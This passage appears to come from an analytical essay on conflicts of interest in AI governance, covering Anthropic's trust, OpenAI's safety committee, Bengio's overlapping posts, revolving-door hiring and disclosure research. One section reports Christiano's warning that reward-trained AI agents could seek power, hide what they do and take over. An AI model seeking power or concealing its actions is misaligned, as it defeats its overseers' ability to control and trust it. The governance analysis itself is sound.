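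The failsafe is the main reason for doubting the trust's power. A 2024 essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that the trust exists to act against the interests of people with a lot of money at stake, so it is worth little if those people can overrule it. It also complained that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders could not tell how large a majority could overrule the trust. The agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026, according to loops.

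Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders get their own class of stock, Class E, which carries votes only on a limited set of matters. If this reading is right, the people the trust is supposed to check can remove that check by agreeing to do so. Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote, which OpenAI's employees did not have when they helped reverse their board's decision in 2023.

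The trustees' power still has some value even though others can remove it, because overruling the trustees would take wide agreement and attract attention, and a trustee could resign and explain why. The trust is therefore better protected against a chief executive acting alone than OpenAI's board was in 2023. It offers much less protection if the founders and most of the staff want to do something dangerous, which could easily happen if they believed a competitor was about to overtake them.

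### Paul Christiano and OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left that September, when the board made the committee independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI announced that managers would brief the committee on safety evaluations of major models, and that the committee could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by its non-profit. Delaware's attorney general accepted the plan on condition that the committee stay within the non-profit and keep its power to halt a release.

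Paul Christiano joined the non-profit's board and this committee in September 2026. He had helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback at OpenAI, and had later founded the Alignment Research Center, served as one of Anthropic's trustees and headed safety at the US government's AI testing centre.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. If the first year passes safely, these figures imply a risk of about 11.5 per cent over the following two, or almost 6 per cent a year, so he expects the danger to grow. He described the numbers as a rough expression of his beliefs, not the output of a model.

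He gave two main reasons for concern. Companies may soon automate AI research, which could make AI advance faster than anyone can make the systems safe. Companies also train AI agents to earn as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

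In November 2026 he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). His estimate may not have risen since September. A 15 per cent chance of a disaster that could kill most people is high by any ordinary standard, so he may have been describing the same estimate in words.

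Christiano continued to criticize the industry publicly after joining OpenAI's board. Unlike Toner, he warned about the whole industry and did not praise a competitor. OpenAI's senior staff had also expressed concern about AI systems that rapidly improve themselves, so his views were less awkward for the company than the CSET paper had been. His independence would face a harder test if he thought OpenAI was about to release a dangerous model and the rest of the committee disagreed.

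### Comparing the four cases

| Test | Karnofsky, 2017 | Toner, 2023 | Anthropic's trustees, late 2026 | Christiano, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | Open Philanthropy received no equity | No equity | No financial stake | Not mentioned in his statement |
| No employment | Worked for the funder; his housemates worked at OpenAI | Worked at Georgetown | Have their main careers elsewhere | Former OpenAI researcher |
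| Secure tenure | A seat linked to a three-year grant | Altman sought her removal; she left after he returned | One-year terms, which fellow trustees can renew | Depends on the non-profit's other directors |
| Access to information | Planned weekly visits | Says Altman withheld information; he and the later board dispute her account | A right to ask, with exceptions | Managers brief the committee |
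| Power to act | One vote, and joint oversight of safety work | One of four votes to dismiss Altman, reversed in four days | Elect and remove four of seven directors; shareholders may be able to overrule them | The committee can halt a release |

The tests for financial stake and employment are the easiest to meet and advertise, but they are the least useful for judging whether a director could stop something dangerous. Karnofsky probably had the best access to information of the four, although his personal ties made him the least detached. Anthropic's trustees have the most formal power over a board, but they exercise it through other people. Christiano's committee has the most direct power over a product.

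### Expertise and borrowed credibility

A respected safety expert on a company's board may notice a danger that other directors would miss. Outsiders may also believe the company is responsible because the expert is on its board, even if nothing else changes.

Hoffman made the second point about Karnofsky in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). He reasoned that if Open Philanthropy's money was not very important to OpenAI, OpenAI must have been getting something else from the deal. He thought it was "mutual validation", since a major funder of AI safety work had publicly associated itself with the company. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

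Hoffman offers a plausible account of what OpenAI gained, but he doesn't show that OpenAI wanted the seat filled for that reason. A participant in the online discussion about the seat recalled Altman as relaxed, more like someone making a friendly invitation than a sale. Start-ups also often give board seats to large backers. The effect on outsiders would have been much the same whatever Altman intended. A young researcher deciding whether to work at OpenAI could reasonably have taken Karnofsky's presence as a sign that people worried about AI risk approved of the company.

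Christiano wrote that his decision to join OpenAI's board was "not an endorsement or criticism" of its safety practices, and that the world should judge AI companies by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. He joined because he thought the danger was serious and that he might reduce it, which would be just as good a reason to join a careless company as a careful one. His presence on the board is therefore very weak evidence about how careful OpenAI is. However, far more people will see his name on a list of directors than will read his statement, and some may take it as an endorsement.

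Leaving such experts off boards would also have a drawback, because a director who has never studied how AI systems fail may accept a reassuring but inadequate test, even with access to the relevant information. Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Anthropic's trust, which he thinks looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic's filing lists AI safety among the trustees' areas of expertise, but none of the four people in office that October had made a career in AI safety research, unlike Christiano. Bernanke and Fontaine know a great deal about how institutions behave under pressure, which also matters, but they would probably need someone else to tell them whether a safety evaluation was sound.

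An expert with ties is probably worth having on a board if the body they join can stop a decision and outsiders can eventually see whether it did. OpenAI's committee formally has that power, but in late 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. As long as they stay confidential, outsiders can't judge the committee by the standard Christiano proposed for the companies.

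## Holding several roles and moving between them

An ethics officer who checks a single appointment, such as any one of Paul Christiano's, will mostly look at the person's interests at that moment. The check can miss how posts held at the same time affect one another, as when an adviser to a research fund also runs an organisation that applies to it. It also can't cover jobs the person takes later, as when someone who advised a government goes to work for a company that their advice affected.

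### Yoshua Bengio's overlapping posts

Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a role announced in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, and has taken on posts with several other public bodies. In *One Expert, Many Seats*, the commentator Peter Kahl (2026) asked who checks how these roles fit together. Kahl presents this as a question for the institutions, not an allegation against Bengio, and nothing below is a finding that he acted improperly.

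| Body | Bengio's role | What the role involves |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Chair; last documented term ended in March 2026 | Setting the report's final scope, choosing its writers and senior advisers, promoting it to policymakers |
| Alignment Project, a British research fund | Member of the advisory board since July 2025 | Guiding the direction and focus of the research |
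| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Chair of its advisory group | Advice to the institute |
| European Union | Member of the AI Act's scientific panel | Advice on applying the Act |
| United Nations | Co-chair of its scientific panel on AI since March 2026, with the journalist Maria Ressa | Leading the panel's assessments of the evidence |
| Mila | Founder | Research institute; employed people who worked on the International AI Safety Report |
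| LawZero | Founder, co-president and scientific director | Non-profit that develops safer AI systems, partly with an Alignment Project grant |

Each of the public appointments is easy to justify, since Bengio is among the most distinguished researchers in the field, but they may not have been decided independently. When Britain appointed him to chair the report, it cited his membership of a UN advisory board as one of his credentials. The sociologist Robert Merton called the tendency of recognition to attract more recognition the Matthew effect. Kahl points out that several bodies may each have decided that Bengio was the best candidate, or the later ones may have relied on the earlier ones, and that outsiders can't tell which happened.

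Overlap also makes it harder to know how much weight to give to agreement between official bodies. According to Mila, the UN panel released its first preliminary report in July 2026, with Bengio as co-chair. Suppose each panel answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80 per cent of the time, and both answers to a question seem equally likely beforehand. The odds that one panel's answer is right are 4 to 1. If a second panel reaches the same answer independently, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. If it merely repeats the first panel's answer, they stay at 4 to 1. Two panels with the same chair but mostly different members would fall somewhere in between. The UN panel has 40 members, so Bengio can't simply carry a conclusion over from one panel to the other. But a minister who hears the same warning from official bodies in London, Ottawa and New York shouldn't count it as three independent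 opinions.

### The contract with Mila

In April 2025 the British government announced that it would pay Mila £720,000 to recruit and employ the people who would produce the next International AI Safety Report, from technical writers to proofreaders. It did not invite competing bids. *International Resource* (2025), the award notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives two main reasons. The writing group had to be accountable to Bengio as chair, and officials thought that contracting its members through his own institute would link them to him directly. The work also needed an organisation that could find the right specialists, and Mila had the largest concentration of academic researchers in deep learning. The department confirmed the award in May, for work from June 2025 to the end of March 2026.

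Mila had already worked on the report. Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, lists an earlier £200,000 contract with the institute. The government also awarded that contract without competition, because officials considered Mila the only possible supplier for technical reasons.

The argument about accountability is reasonable, because someone who has to answer for a report needs authority over the people drafting it. But that authority also makes the drafters less independent. Bengio, the chair, chose the writers, and the institute he founded paid them, so they were not independent of him by the definition used for company directors. The experts whom governments nominated to advise on the first report did not depend on him in this way, so they were better placed to object if they thought he was overstating or understating a risk.

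The department confirmed in its notice that it had prepared a conflicts assessment, as British procurement law requires. According to Kahl, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would publish the assessment or at least a summary. A minister replied that the law requires officials only to confirm that they carried out an assessment, and that they had confirmed this. The minister did not say in the reply whether a summary would follow.

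The assessment may well have been thorough, but without a summary, outsiders can't tell whether officials considered only the contract or also the other work Bengio was doing, or was about to do, for the same government.

### The Alignment Project and LawZero

In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. The UK government named Bengio as one of the project's expert advisers at the launch. The advisers "guide the direction and research focus" of the project, according to the institute.

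By February 2026 the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects, including one from LawZero, from more than 800 applications. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes LawZero's project first and identifies Bengio as the organisation's founder. LawZero is developing a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The system also tracks where its information came from and how reliable each source is.

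In October 2026 the government was asked in the House of Lords what part the advisory board plays in funding decisions, which interests its members had declared, what arrangements existed for recusal (standing aside from a decision), and how much LawZero had received. According to Kahl's account of the answer, the government said that LawZero's grant was worth up to £697,756 over 21 months, for staff costs and overheads, and that the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". It did not address declarations or recusal. The members may have made full declarations, but the public cannot tell from the published answer.

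The rules of the first round support the government's account of selection. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, staff first judged short proposals on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the quality of the team. Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to improve their proposals with a research sponsor, and a panel independent of the sponsors assessed the final versions. LawZero's grant is within the normal range of £50,000 to £1 million. The guidance has no rule about applications from advisers' own organisations.

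Keeping advisers out of selection removes the most obvious danger, that Bengio might help choose his own organisation, but an adviser could still influence the criteria. If an adviser persuades a fund to prioritise systems that check one another's reasoning, and then applies with such a system, even a fair panel will give the application a high mark for relevance.

The fund opened for applications on the day the government announced the board, so Bengio could have shaped the first call for proposals as an adviser only if officials had consulted the board's members while preparing the call. The government could settle this by publishing the date it first consulted the board.

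The breadth of the first call also suggests that nobody wrote it to suit one applicant. Its main questions were how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. Almost any project on alignment would fit one of them, and the winners included economists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists. Later rounds deserve more attention, because the institute planned to open the next one in summer 2026, when the board would have existed for about a year and had ample opportunity to influence the priorities.

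Zico Kolter, like Bengio, is an adviser with a second connection to the project. He is on OpenAI's board and leads its safety committee, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted. OpenAI later contributed £5.6 million to the fund. OpenAI says its money doesn't influence selection and only lets the fund support more projects that have already been vetted. That is plausible for the first round, which OpenAI joined late. But the guidance allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria, so the assurance would be less convincing in a round that OpenAI supported from the start. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, whose advisory group Bengio chairs, is also a funder.

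Kahl mainly argues that officials can justify each decision separately even if nobody has considered the decisions together. A procurement assessment covers a contract, a grant panel covers applications, and an appointments process covers a candidate's suitability. He asks only that each institution consider an expert's other roles where they affect the job it is giving that expert. He doesn't want an international supervisor of experts, and accepts that a British department can't audit appointments made by Canada or the UN.

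Officials at Britain's AI Security Institute could have written a single page listing what Bengio did for them, what his organisations received from them, and which decisions he should stay out of. They would not have needed to consult another government, because the institute hosted the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, ran the Alignment Project, and belonged to the department that signed the contract with Mila. They may have written such a page, in which case publishing it would take very little work and answer most of Kahl's questions.

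### Matt Clifford, ARIA and Anthropic

British officials examined whether Matt Clifford could hold two roles at once. He chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, and had earlier advised the prime minister on AI. On 31 July 2026, officials learned that he intended to take a job at Anthropic and remain ARIA's chair. In August they decided that he could do both if he stood aside from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not let the company profit from what he learned at ARIA.

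The job became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she described the new post as a global lobbying role. She saw a clear conflict of interest because ARIA spends public money on research, much of it involving AI. She also asked whether the government thought any conflict was too serious to manage through recusal.

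Clifford resigned as chair on 6 September, saying he did not want his role at Anthropic to distract from ARIA's work. The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), set out the arrangements in a letter to Onwurah. Clifford would stay until 6 November while the department arranged the search for a successor. During that time ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying the restrictions.

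McDonald expressed confidence in these measures but did not say when a conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve. That would depend in practice on how much of the job the person could still do. A member of a large board can easily miss one vote about a company, but the chair of an agency with many AI projects might have to miss a substantial part of its work. Colleagues who know where the chair works may also be influenced even when the chair leaves the room. It is hard to see how the August arrangements could have satisfied Onwurah, though Clifford's resignation doesn't prove that they would have failed.

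His case also involves a move between jobs. McDonald's letter gives the date on which officials learned of Clifford's plans, but not the date on which he and Anthropic began to discuss them. Restrictions that officials agree in August can't cover decisions made in June, so the date of the first serious conversation about a job matters more than the date of the announcement. None of this is evidence that any ARIA decision favoured Anthropic.

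### From California's working group to Anthropic

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead California's working group on frontier AI from September 2024 to June 2025. SB 53, a state law that applies to Anthropic, drew on the group's report. Cuéllar became one of Anthropic's trustees in January 2026 and left the trust that August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, responsible for policy and relations with governments worldwide.

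A job that began in 2026 could have influenced a report published in 2025 only if someone already hoped for or expected it, and the dates don't show whether anyone did. Better evidence would be a record of when Cuéllar and Anthropic first discussed a position, or a change in his views with no other explanation.

The content of the advice is only weak evidence about whether one of the leaders was trying to please a future employer. The working group favoured disclosure, which would have placed little burden on Anthropic, but it also wanted independent assessment, which would have let outsiders test the company's claims. The group had two co-leaders and many other writers and reviewers, so one leader would have had trouble favouring a future employer unnoticed.

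Cuéllar's experience is a simpler explanation for the later job. He had been a justice of the California Supreme Court, worked in three presidential administrations and led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A company that wanted someone to deal with governments would have had good reason to hire him whether or not the working group's advice suited it. Companies also tend to recruit people who already share their general outlook. Anthropic would probably have wanted him whether or not his advice was honest, so his hiring is very weak evidence either way.

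The job does show that public advisory work can be valuable to a company, since Anthropic's announcement lists Cuéllar's leadership of the working group among his qualifications. Cuéllar may never have thought about this in 2025, but future leaders of similar groups can see that the post may lead to a job at a company. That could give them a reason to avoid offending companies.

Cuéllar's move from the trust is more troubling than his move from California. Anthropic's trustees have to be willing to use their power against the company's managers, but even a trustee who owns no shares may hope for a senior job that those managers can offer. Cuéllar had been a trustee for about seven months when he gave up his seat to join the company, so he did not hold both posts at once. During those months, the trustees chose a new director. Nothing in the announcement suggests that he or the other trustees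 were lenient with Anthropic.

Cuéllar said he took the job because democracies must set the terms on which AI advances, and no place was more important for this work than Anthropic. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, praised his judgement and commitment to the public good. Both statements may be sincere, but they are also what one would expect when a company announces a senior appointment. Publishing when the job talks began, and whether Cuéllar took part in any of the trust's decisions after that, would be more useful for assessing the trust's independence.

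### Counting the revolving door

The movement of people between government, advisory bodies and the companies their work affects is known as the revolving door. In August 2026 the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns to limit corporate influence on government, published a list of more than 100 former senior Biden administration officials who had gone to work in the AI industry.

For *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), the Revolving Door Project searched for people who had worked in the executive branch under President Biden and were now employees or directors of AI companies. It judged seniority from job titles and the scope of the work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. Companies qualified only if their business depended heavily on AI, rather than merely using it, but the group still counted chipmakers,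 military contractors, lobbying groups, investment firms and consultancies with clients in the industry.

OpenAI had hired 22 of these officials, Anthropic 14, Meta nine and the data company Palantir three, according to the Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). More than half of the people on the list had gone to other employers. Several of the officials had moved to work closely related to their old jobs. A former defence official now leads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government, and a former Department of Homeland Security official who set up the department's first AI task force leads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies.

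The list is good evidence that the movement is common, and it is probably incomplete, since the researchers could only find people whose new jobs were public. It is much weaker evidence that the movement is unusual, because the group doesn't report how many senior Biden officials there were, or how many went into banking, law or universities. Without those figures, a reader can't tell whether AI companies hired a surprising share of them. Political appointees also had to find new work when Trump took office in January 2025, just as AI companies were expanding quickly. The group acknowledges that the new administration may have pushed out some career officials who had meant to stay, but argues that they could have found jobs outside AI and outside government relations.

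The numbers also don't measure influence. Anthropic had hired fewer of these officials than OpenAI, but the newsletter reports that it spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 ($3.53 million against $2.22 million). Some of the people on the list may never contact their old departments. The Revolving Door Project aims to persuade a future Democratic administration not to give senior posts, especially in AI policy or procurement, to people from the industry. Listing only Biden officials suits that aim, but it means the list can't show whether Democrats move to AI companies more often than Republicans.

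People have moved both into and out of government under the Trump administration. Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he became the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. He played a central part in the AI Action Plan. In May 2026 he helped negotiate an agreement under which Google, Microsoft and xAI give the government access to new models before release, with 30 days to assess their abilities and security risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* that Krishnan would leave at the end of June and start an outside institution to continue influencing AI policy.

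A policy institution isn't an AI company, so a count like the Revolving Door Project's might leave him out. He could still have considerable influence there, because he knows the officials who will apply the agreement and the companies that signed it. How much the public should worry depends mainly on who funds the institution. It would have an institutional conflict of interest if it relied on Andreessen Horowitz or the three companies, but much less of one if it had many unconnected donors.

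### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period is a fixed time after leaving a post when someone may not take certain jobs or lobby their former colleagues. American law bars many senior federal officials, for a year after they leave, from lobbying their old department on someone else's behalf, but it generally allows them to join a company at once and advise it behind the scenes. For most of Biden's appointees, the year had ended by January 2026, seven months before the Revolving Door Project published its list.

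These rules address two worries. The first is that officials will favour a possible employer while still in office. A delay weakens that temptation by making the job less attractive and less certain. The second is that former officials will use their contacts and confidential knowledge for a company. A delay helps here too, because contacts change jobs and information goes out of date. A clear rule can also protect honest people from suspicion. If Cuéllar had been subject to one and followed it, fewer people would have wondered about his advice.

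The main argument against long delays is that few people understand frontier AI well, and governments already struggle to hire them. An engineer who leaves an AI company for a public post usually accepts lower pay. If engineers also had to stay out of the industry for two years afterwards, many would refuse the post, because knowledge in this field is often out of date after two years. Only people with savings or a secure university post could still afford to serve. Cuéllar has a chair at Stanford, but a 28-year-old who tests models for a government agency probably has no such post to return to.

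Moving between roles can also improve the companies. Christiano went from the government's testing centre to an OpenAI committee that can stop the release of a model. A strict ban on such moves might have kept him off the committee, and his place might have gone to someone who knew less about how safety tests fail. Supporters of cooling-off periods could answer that few former officials join safety committees, and that a company has more to gain from hiring them to win contracts or weaken a law. That is a good reason for the rule to restrict the work former officials can do rather than which employers they can join.

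The length of a ban makes a large difference. If California had barred the leaders of its working group from posts connected with frontier AI companies for a year after their June 2025 report, Cuéllar could not have become a trustee in January 2026, but he could have taken the job at Anthropic that August. A two-year ban would have prevented both until June 2027. It might also have led him, or someone equally qualified, to turn the governor down in 2024, when the role on offer was purely advisory.

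A ban on lobbying about the matters one worked on is easier to justify than a ban on employment. It targets the contacts and inside knowledge that worry people most, and it lets technical specialists return to technical work. It should probably last longer for someone who awarded money or negotiated with companies than for someone who was one of many authors of a public report. But a lobbying ban does little to reduce the temptation to please a future employer, because the person could still take the job. To address that, officials and advisers would have to report serious job talks with a company as soon as they begin, and stay out of decisions that affect it from then on.

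## Disclosure, recusal and other safeguards

Two common safeguards are disclosure, such as an adviser reporting job talks with a company, and recusal, such as the adviser then staying out of decisions about that company. Organisations can also require divestment, limit who may serve, or separate themselves structurally from interested parties, for example by pooling donations or refusing company money. The table ranks safeguards from weakest to strongest, with stronger ones relying less on the adviser or the audience to correct for the conflict.

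| Safeguard | How it works | Risk it removes | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The person reports their interests to an institution or the public | An audience that knows nothing about the interest | The interest itself, and any bias in the advice |
| Recusal | The person stands aside from particular decisions | A conflicted voice and vote in those decisions | Influence on earlier work and on colleagues |
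| Divestment | The person sells or gives away a stake | Profit from later decisions | Influence the stake has already had; friendships and job hopes |
| Limits on who may serve | The body turns away people with certain jobs, contracts or holdings | A direct tie to an affected party during the term | Jobs taken afterwards; a loss of expertise |
| Structural separation | The body refuses interested money, or pools it so that no donor controls any piece of work | Dependence of the whole body on one donor | Dependence on others for information; a shared outlook among staff |

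A stronger safeguard usually costs more money or means losing more expertise, so the strongest isn't always the right one. The five safeguards also address different problems. Selling shares, for example, doesn't reduce an employer's dependence on one donor.

Recusal works best when decisions are separate and someone can check the work a person did before stepping aside. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI companies on how much they disclose, gives an example in a footnote. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, started a job in October 2025 at Google, which the index scores. The team had settled all the scores by then, he took no further part, and his co-author Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions. The review was needed because stepping aside could not affect the work Klyman had already done. Recusal is harder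 on a panel that writes one report about AI as a whole. A member who sits out the discussion of her employer's model may still help decide how the report describes the dangers of such models in general.

Divestment ends a financial interest, as when Dan Hendrycks gave up his stake in Gray Swan, but only if it covers every relevant holding. The dispute over David Sacks's waivers was about whether his divestment had done so. Structural separation can leave an organization dependent on AI companies in other ways. The evaluator METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, so a company can't punish a bad result by withholding a fee. But METR needs the companies to give it access to the models, and it has used computing credits they provided.

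### Experiments on disclosure

Disclosure is popular because it is easy and excludes nobody. It protects the audience only if people discount the advice by roughly the right amount and advisers don't change their advice in response. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) tested both conditions in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

The researchers asked students to estimate the value of coins in glass jars. These estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Other students, the advisers, could examine the jars closely, and each sent an estimator a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more when their estimator was accurate, and others when their estimator guessed high. The researchers told only some of the estimators paired with this second group of advisers how their adviser earned money.

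Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with a conflict suggested about $20 when it was secret and about $24 when the estimator knew about it. Estimators who knew discounted the advice more, guessing about $6 below the suggestion instead of about $3, but this didn't cancel the extra $4 the advisers had added. Their guesses rose from about $17 to about $18. Estimators earned less with disclosure than without it, and advisers earned more.

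Cain and his colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, and that advisers may also feel entitled to push their own interest once they have given a warning.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a proposed audit rule would cost developers $10 million a year. An adviser whose start-up would have to pay doesn't disclose this and puts the cost at $14 million. A legislator who knows nothing about the start-up takes off $1 million out of ordinary caution and works with $13 million. If the adviser instead discloses the start-up and says $18 million, the legislator might take off $3 million and work with $15 million. Her discount has tripled, but her estimate is now $5 million too high instead of $3 million. Disclosure would have made her estimate more accurate only if she had taken off more than $5 million and less than $11 million, since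 too large a discount would also mislead her.

The coin experiment was a single short exchange between strangers, none of whom had a reputation to protect. AI advisers usually work in public and want to be invited back. Disclosure worked better in several of the later experiments that changed some of the coin experiment's conditions.

In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (2009), Bryan Church and Xi Kuang let the people receiving advice pay to punish an adviser. Disclosure combined with this threat made advice less biased. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and many who expected to disclose the conflict turned it down. Sah (2019) found that disclosure can reduce bias where advisers are used to putting clients first, because it reminds them of that duty.

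How the audience learns of the interest also matters. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but could feel more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing it would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when the information came from someone other than the adviser, or when people could decide in private. A written declaration on an institution's website meets both conditions, unlike a witness telling a senator in person about her shares.

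Experts have trouble using disclosures too. Leslie John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) ran a trial at a medical journal in which only some peer reviewers saw the authors' declared interests. Across 1,480 manuscripts, reviewers who saw them gave nearly the same ratings as those who did not. In an earlier experiment by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), doctors who were told that industry had paid for a drug trial marked it down whether it was rigorous or weak. They knew that an interest existed but had no good way to judge how much it had affected the trial.

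Sah and Loewenstein's result is probably the most encouraging for official panels, because it doesn't depend on readers correctly adjusting for a declared conflict. A scientist who knows that the public will see her declaration may decline a consultancy before she joins a panel. She has less reason to decline it if only a few officials will see the declaration.

### How the UN chose its scientific panel

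The United Nations relies heavily on disclosure for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa co-chair. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They write a yearly report that should inform policy without prescribing it. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.

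The resolution requires candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, and requires members to keep doing so after their appointment. A June draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged disclosure, although it specified "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The next draft made disclosure compulsory but dropped those three adjectives. This was probably an improvement, since a requirement is stronger than a detailed request. But the final text doesn't say who should judge the declarations, whether the public may see them, or what should happen when a conflict is serious.

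An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, and Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 of them. The FAQ lists the selection criteria as expertise, range of disciplines, and balance of geography and gender. It describes the disclosure rule separately and doesn't explain whether any candidate's interests counted against them.

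The UN General Assembly appointed all 40 members of its AI panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. An American representative objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, the Inquirer reported. Ukraine supported the panel but raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

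Most members are academics, but the United Nations' *Panel Members* page also lists the head of a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, a leader of AI research at Google DeepMind, a research director at Meta and the chief scientist of Salesforce. Another member is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank, and several members have co-founded smaller AI companies. The United Nations (2026) described the whole panel in a press release as "composed of independent scientists and experts".

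A member who serves in a personal capacity doesn't speak for their employer but isn't independent of it, because the employer still pays their salary and can dismiss them. Even if the company scientists are entirely candid, they have a conflict of interest whenever the panel assesses the risks of products like their employers'.

### The missing declarations

The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026. A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden pointed out in Tech Policy Press that the UN had published no declarations of individual members' interests (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). The panel's report names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which draws on a technology fortune. It doesn't give the amounts, the conditions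 attached, or how much of the support was in kind.

Naming the donors arguably satisfies the resolution, which asks only that voluntary contributions be public, but readers still can't tell how much Omidyar gave. Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture and that they don't doubt members' integrity. They also disclosed that one of them, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel. The website's editor added that the site has received money from Omidyar too. These disclosures took up a few lines, which suggests that a basic declaration takes little work.

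The critics were also unhappy with how the panel reached its conclusions. Its mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, but the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) presents "a broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. According to a United Nations transcript, Ressa defended the method at the launch by saying that 40 people who have to agree "build toward the center", so the report contains the least that all of them accept. The panel wrote the report in about a month and a half.

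Knowing members' interests is more important when a panel seeks consensus. Four company employees could not outvote 36 colleagues, but when the panel is looking for wording that everybody can accept, a few persistent members can get a sentence softened, or strengthened if they think the danger from AI is extreme. Readers could judge this influence better if the panel showed where its members had disagreed.

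Tucker and colleagues are less convincing when they suggest that the report's emphasis on catastrophic risk mirrors the research of its most prominent members. The executive summary covers sexual abuse images, mental health and misinformation before catastrophe. Still, it is reasonable for them to ask the panel to explain how it chose its topics.

In September the dispute turned to particular donors when Nafeez Ahmed, a journalist at the British news outlet Byline Times, reported that the panel had "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants" it had assessed. His headline, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (2026), presents this as a UN admission, but admitting a conflict does not mean admitting that anyone changed a finding.

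The right remedy depends on where such a tie lies. If the donor supports the panel's own budget, the conflict is institutional, so pooled funding would help but declarations by members would not. If the donor supports a member's laboratory or non-profit, that member can declare the money and stand aside from the passages it affects. The resolution already required members to disclose ties of this second kind to the UN, but the public couldn't see whether they had. Publishing the disclosures would have let outsiders see any declared ties and notice missing ones before a newspaper reported on them.

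### How other scientific bodies handle interests

Other scientific bodies differ mainly in how much they publish and in what they do about a conflict once they know of it.

| Body | Who can see members' interests | What happens when there is a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone, through a searchable database of individual forms | Drug company employees can't sit on its committees; other ties restrict a member's role |
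| World Health Organization (WHO) | The public, in a summary before meetings and in reports | Officials can admit the expert with a disclosure, exclude them from part of the work, or exclude them entirely |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | A standing committee, in confidence | The author resolves the conflict or leaves, with rare exceptions that the panel explains publicly |
| Scientific panel under the EU's AI Act | Anyone | No employees of AI providers, and no contractors whose independence the contract could affect |
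| UN scientific panel on AI | The UN; it had published no individual declarations by July 2026 | The founding resolution sets no rule |

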